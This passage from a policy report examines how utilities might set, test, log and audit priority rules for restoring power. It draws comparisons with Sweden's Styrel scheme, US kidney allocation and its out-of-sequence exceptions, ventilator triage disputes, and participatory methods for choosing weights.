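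*Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* describes similar work on lungs, which led to a rule that took effect on 9 March 2023. According to *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, the score behind that rule has six components, including expected survival with and without a transplant. Good tools don't guarantee that a rule will ever take effect, however. The kidney project stalled in July 2025, according to the *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2025) from OPTN, the national network that sets US transplant policy.

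### Sweden's eight classes

Sweden has an explicit national scheme, Styrel, for deciding whose power to protect when supply runs short. Krisinformation.se's *Reserve power and the “Styrel” system* translates the name, a Swedish abbreviation, as "steering electricity to prioritised power consumers". The scheme applies to load shedding, not storm repairs.

Public bodies sort important sites into eight classes. The first two cover sites that matter within hours, first for life and health, then for keeping society running. The next two cover sites that matter for the same reasons over days. Sites of great economic value come fifth, followed by those that matter for the environment, those of social and cultural value, and finally everyone else. Große and Olausson (2023) report in *Is There Enough Power?* that an earlier draft put the environment ahead of the economy.

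Grid companies switch lines rather than single sites, so a spreadsheet adds up the scores of the sites on each line. This can produce odd results. If a class 1 site earned seven points and a class 7 site earned one, a line with eight museums would outrank a line with one hospital. The procedure encourages municipalities to check their lists, which gives them a chance to catch such results.

The reasons for a ranking get lost more easily than the ranking itself. Municipalities send their county a ranked list of power lines without naming the sites each line serves, so the county must merge the lists without knowing whether one town's top line serves a hospital and another's serves a preschool. Grid companies also found that some line names in the final lists were missing or different from the ones they had supplied.

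Große and Olausson's 2015–2018 research project found that 40% of municipal officials in the second planning round had not taken part in the first. In several cases, officials copied the old priorities without much new analysis. They also listed mostly municipal sites and left out many private ones. A priority statement should therefore give a reason and a date for every entry, and each entry should expire unless someone renews it.

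Ramboll's *Stöd i tolkning av Styrels prioritetsklasser* (2023), a guide for Swedish officials, explains that facilities essential to the power system itself rank above class 1 and stay off the municipal lists. That could prevent a repeat of the Texas gas problem if someone identifies the facilities. When Ramboll wrote the guide, Sweden had never had to order disconnections because of a power shortage, so the plans had not been tested in practice.

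### Replaying past storms

A replay should first reproduce what happened under the old rule. Otherwise, a new rule may look better only because the simulation leaves out flooded roads and tired crews, a problem that also affected Eversource's mileage comparison.

*A discrete time simulation model for kidney allocation in Germany* shows how planners can properly test a change in priorities and see who would lose before they change the real rule. The researchers simulated the years 2006 to 2017 and checked that waiting lists, transplants and expected survival closely matched the historical record. They then removed from the model a programme that directs some kidneys to older patients. In the simulation, younger adults' waits became less unequal and overall survival improved slightly, but older patients had less access to transplants.

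For a utility, the results should show typical and longest waits in each area and for each type of facility, and how many device users' batteries ran out before power returned. The simulation should use only the information the real dispatcher had at the time. If it used repair times that crews discovered later, it would make choices that nobody could have made during the storm.

Access to data is a practical obstacle to testing a controller's priorities. Tallahassee gave researchers household records only after they signed a non-disclosure agreement, according to *Uncertainty-aware Predict-Then-Optimize Framework for Equitable Post-Disaster Power Restoration*. A regulator could hold such records and use them to test rules that residents' groups or researchers propose, without releasing anyone's address.

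### Logging what people overrule

For each donated kidney in the United States, a computer ranks the eligible patients. The local organisation that handles the organ sometimes skips part of the list, and the reason is recorded as a code. OPTN's *Allocation out of sequence* lists codes for operational problems, a donor's medical urgency, attempts to place an organ quickly, and "other".

Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, used the codes to count kidneys transplanted out of sequence. The number rose from 328 in 2020 to 4,595 in 2024, or 22.6% of all transplants from deceased donors that year. The skipping also began earlier on the list, typically at place 466 in 2020 and place 29 in 2024.

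The usual justification for allocating kidneys out of sequence is that some are hard to place and would otherwise be wasted. To test this, researchers examined 4,313 donors who each had one kidney allocated in the normal order and the other out of sequence.

| Recipients | Normal order | Out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| Privately insured | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Transplanted before needing dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |

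Patients and transplants survived about equally well in both groups. Two kidneys from one donor can still differ, for instance from damage during removal, so the comparison doesn't prove that any particular decision was wrong. But poor organ quality is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. By 2024, "other" was also the most common reason recorded for refusing these kidneys before the skipping began. In an interview in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*, Yu (2026) said that this category adds to the lack of transparency. Yu's co-author Joel Adler said there is little debate that some rescue route is necessary.

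A dispatch log would need more detail than a code. In the three-job example, an entry might record that the program proposed C-B-A and that the best rejected option, B-C-A, would save $178,200 but add 36 device-user hours. It would also note that the dispatcher sent the crew to B first because an inspector had reported a flooded road to C. Auditors could check whether overrides consistently favoured some areas by comparing similar repairs in the same storm, much as Yu and colleagues compared kidneys from the same donor.

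The opposite problem is a dispatcher who approves everything. A high approval rate doesn't prove this, since most of a good program's proposals should be accepted. A better check is to plant mistakes during drills, such as a clinic wrongly marked as having a generator, and count how many the dispatchers catch. If they catch few, they may need more time or fewer proposals to review.

Operators also need room for judgement, because they have information that the program lacks. The sensitivity test suggests where to allow it. A dispatcher could choose freely between C and B, which are nearly tied, but would have to give a reason for moving A to the front.

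Someone also has to be able to read the log. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that European law requires to explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence. A utility that buys a controller should therefore insist on owning the controller's logs.

### Who should choose the weights?

Surveys can rule out some options, but they rarely produce a weight that a controller could use. Murray-Tuite (2024), in *Public Perception of Power Restoration Priorities*, analysed a survey in which about 1,700 people ranked six rules for restoring power and transport after a disaster. About 43% put essential services first, and 48% put "those who pay the most" last. Respondents with a whole-house battery had 59% lower odds of putting the highest payers last. These respondents have the least to lose from a slow repair, so it is worth checking whose answers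 a survey contains.

A planner could use a choice experiment, which asks people to choose between specific outcomes, to find out how many homes should wait for one hospital. Knowing only that people favour hospitals isn't enough to set that number. Suppose half of respondents would restore ten device users before 1,000 homes, and the other half would restore the homes first. On average, respondents would then be giving one device user the same priority as 100 homes.

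At $2.50 per home, that comes to only $250 an hour, although it sounds generous. This is below the $267 threshold, so the program would repair line C last. The respondents compared device users with homes, and nobody told them that businesses were in the same queue. A useful experiment would have to show people the whole repair order that their answers imply.

Another approach lets the people affected build the rule. *WeBuildAI*, a 2019 paper by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, describes a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends donated food to other organisations. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff compared possible deliveries two at a time, weighing travel distance against poverty and other factors. Software turned each person's answers into a model of that person's priorities. For each donation, it used each model to rank the possible recipients, combined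 the rankings using a voting rule, and showed the top recipients to a staff member. In a test on past donations, the method sent more food to poorer areas without longer journeys.

The voting method was the Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking. In a repair queue, it could pick an order that most voters like less than another. Suppose one voter cares about customers and ranks the lines A-C-B, one cares about money and ranks them B-A-C, and one cares about device users and ranks them C-A-B. With two points for first place and one for second, A gets four points, C three and B two, so the winning order is A-C-B. But C-B-A loses less money than A-C-B and leaves device users without power for fewer hours, so two of the three voters would prefer it. They should vote on complete plans and their consequences instead of adding up points for individual lines.

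The results of even a well-designed exercise depend on who takes part. Larkin (2022) reports in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* that 431 people compared pairs of patient profiles to help set weights for the new kidney allocation score. About 65% were transplant-hospital professionals, 10% were patients and 1% were members of the general public or others. Overall, participants gave the most weight to medical urgency and the least to a short journey for the organ, but the weights differed between groups.

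Larkin also gives a version that weights six groups equally. This reduces the professionals' influence but gives about four people from the smallest group a sixth of the total weight. Larkin warns that the exercise is not a public opinion survey, and the committee was free to depart from it. A utility would face the same difficulty, since device users are a small minority and many are too ill to attend meetings. Paying a panel that includes them, and visiting those who can't travel, would probably give better answers than an open website.

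### Disputes over kidneys and ventilators

US kidney allocation long relied mainly on waiting time. *Challenges in Organ Transplantation* describes the objection that this gave some long-lasting kidneys to patients with few years to live. In 2011 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) proposed a rule that would have matched most kidneys to patients close to the donor's age. Critics called this age discrimination, and the network dropped the age matching. The rule that took effect in 2014 considers patients' expected survival mostly when allocating the best fifth of kidneys. Because the proposal was public, opponents could get it changed before it affected any patients.

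A priority statement should list data sources as well as weights, because an input can cause harm even when anyone can read the rule. Doctors use a formula to estimate kidney function from a blood test, and an older version raised the result by about 16% to 18% for Black patients, according to ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates*. Under a public rule, patients generally start to earn waiting time for a transplant once their result falls to 20. A Black patient whose result would otherwise have been 18 scored about 21 and earned none.

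OPTN later gave affected patients back the waiting time they had lost. A utility can't give back lost hours of power, but it could correct the data, pay compensation or raise a street's priority in the next storm.

A triage rule can go unnoticed until people expect to need it, as happened with ventilators in 2020. Alabama's 2010 emergency criteria listed severe intellectual disability among the reasons to withhold a ventilator. Disability groups complained to the federal government in March 2020, and by 8 April the state had agreed to withdraw the criteria. New York's 2015 guidelines allowed hospitals to reassess home ventilator users who came in for emergency care, and those users could in principle lose their ventilators to other patients. Disability groups objected, and many home users feared going to hospital, although the state never put the guidelines into effect.

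An unwritten rule could have contained the same bias, and doctors might have applied it without anyone outside the hospital finding out. But as the New York case shows, a published rule can frighten people even if nobody ever uses it.

### Four conditions for legitimate rationing

In the 1990s the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin asked how health insurers could refuse some treatments legitimately when people disagree about what is fair. They proposed four conditions:

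- **Publicity:** the rule and the reasons for it are open to everyone.
- **Relevance:** the reasons are ones that people looking for fair terms can accept as relevant.
- **Appeal:** people can challenge decisions, and new evidence or arguments can change them.
- **Enforcement:** someone makes sure that the other three conditions hold.

These conditions rule out some reasons. The relevance test allows a clinic's lack of a generator to count, but not a customer's call to the chief executive. The conditions don't produce a number, so a factory owner and a ventilator user could accept the same procedure and still disagree about $6,000.

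### Publishing the criteria but not the sites

Sweden shares its criteria but protects the results to reduce the risk of helping attackers. Ramboll's guide contains no sensitive information and encourages wide distribution, but it says a completed ranking may need protection. US transplant policy similarly distinguishes between rules and people. Under changes announced in December 2025, a public website will list each transplant centre's waiting-list criteria, according to the National Kidney Foundation's *NKF Supports the Department of Health and Human Services’ New Kidney Transplant* (2025).

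When a utility keeps its list of priority sites confidential, residents can't check whether it has classified a particular site correctly. An auditor with access to the list could check a random sample and publish the error rate. Secrecy also protects less than it seems to, because anyone can see which streets keep their lights on during load shedding.

Published criteria may also attract lobbying. When Sweden came close to a shortage in late 2022, officials received many questions about who had priority and how a business could get on the list. Organisations may also change their behaviour to gain priority. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) documents how hospitals and others respond strategically to changes in allocation rules. A company might likewise describe a warehouse as a medical supplier, or put off buying a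 generator because having one would lower its priority.

A utility could require sites that want protection to provide evidence for their claims and meet a minimum standard of backup power. It could also publish each class's share of load every year, so that people would notice if the top class kept growing. A powerful customer could still influence the criteria, but it could also lobby for a place on a secret list, and then nobody else would know to object.

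Lawyers may worry that explicit weights invite lawsuits. A figure of $6,000 an hour would look terrible in court if a device user had died while the crew was at a factory. The kidney case suggests that a vague policy can lead to lawsuits too. In a proposed class action, patients claim that the United Network for Organ Sharing, which ran the transplant system, encouraged hospitals to use the race-based formula. In September 2026 the organisation asked to be removed from the case, arguing that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated the scores, as Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* reports.

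Some weights carry more legal risk when they are explicit. The Social Vulnerability Index includes racial and ethnic minority status, so an American utility that used the full index could face a discrimination claim. It could instead use medical need, income or time already waited, but these might miss harms that the full index would capture. Lawmakers could also protect utilities that follow approved weights, as long as the protection didn't cover careless data handling or unexplained overrides.

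### Appeals before, during and after a storm

Dispatchers can't hear appeals during an outage, so most appeals have to come earlier, when a clinic can challenge its priority class and residents can challenge the algorithm's weights. Alabama's ventilator criteria changed within weeks because people objected before any hospital had to apply them. But few people read a utility's plans when there is no outage, so sending each customer a short notice of their own priority status would help more than a public hearing about the whole system.

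During the storm, appeals could be limited to facts that someone can check quickly. If a nursing home reports that its generator has failed, the dispatcher can update the entry and rerun the program. An argument that nursing homes should get higher priority would have to wait until after the storm. A telephone line for corrections favours people who have a working phone and the confidence to call, as Tallahassee's repair requests did. Staff should therefore call registered device users themselves.

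The review afterwards can consider everything else. It would compare the waits with those the replay predicted, examine the overrides and hear from people who waited longest. It shouldn't change a weight just because one storm ended badly, since a good rule can have an unlucky result. Testing the proposed weight on several past storms would show whether it helps in general or only in that storm. The review should also look into deaths even if no family complains, because those who died can't appeal.

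### Making someone check

Bioethics Today's *AOOS Reflects an Opportunity for Better, Inclusive, Policy-Making* argues that a policy loses legitimacy when people break it a fifth of the time. The kidney codes made it possible to count the growing number of exceptions from 2020, but the federal government did not direct the transplant network to tighten its definitions and propose a compliance plan until 21 February 2025 (OPTN, 2025). HRSA's *HHS Expands Oversight of Organ Transplant System with New Surveillance Tool* describes the tool that the responsible federal agency now has for tracking departures from the ranking.

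The delay suggests that a log should come with a rule for when someone must act on it. A regulator could require an investigation whenever dispatchers overrule more than a set share of proposals, or whenever overrides lengthen waits much more in one kind of area than in others. The threshold shouldn't be so low that dispatchers avoid justified overrides to stay under it.

Energy regulators are only beginning to work on this. Britain's regulator, Ofgem, is consulting on good-practice guidance for checking AI systems, according to its *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*. Guidance can describe a good log, but a condition in a utility's licence would give the regulator more power to require one.
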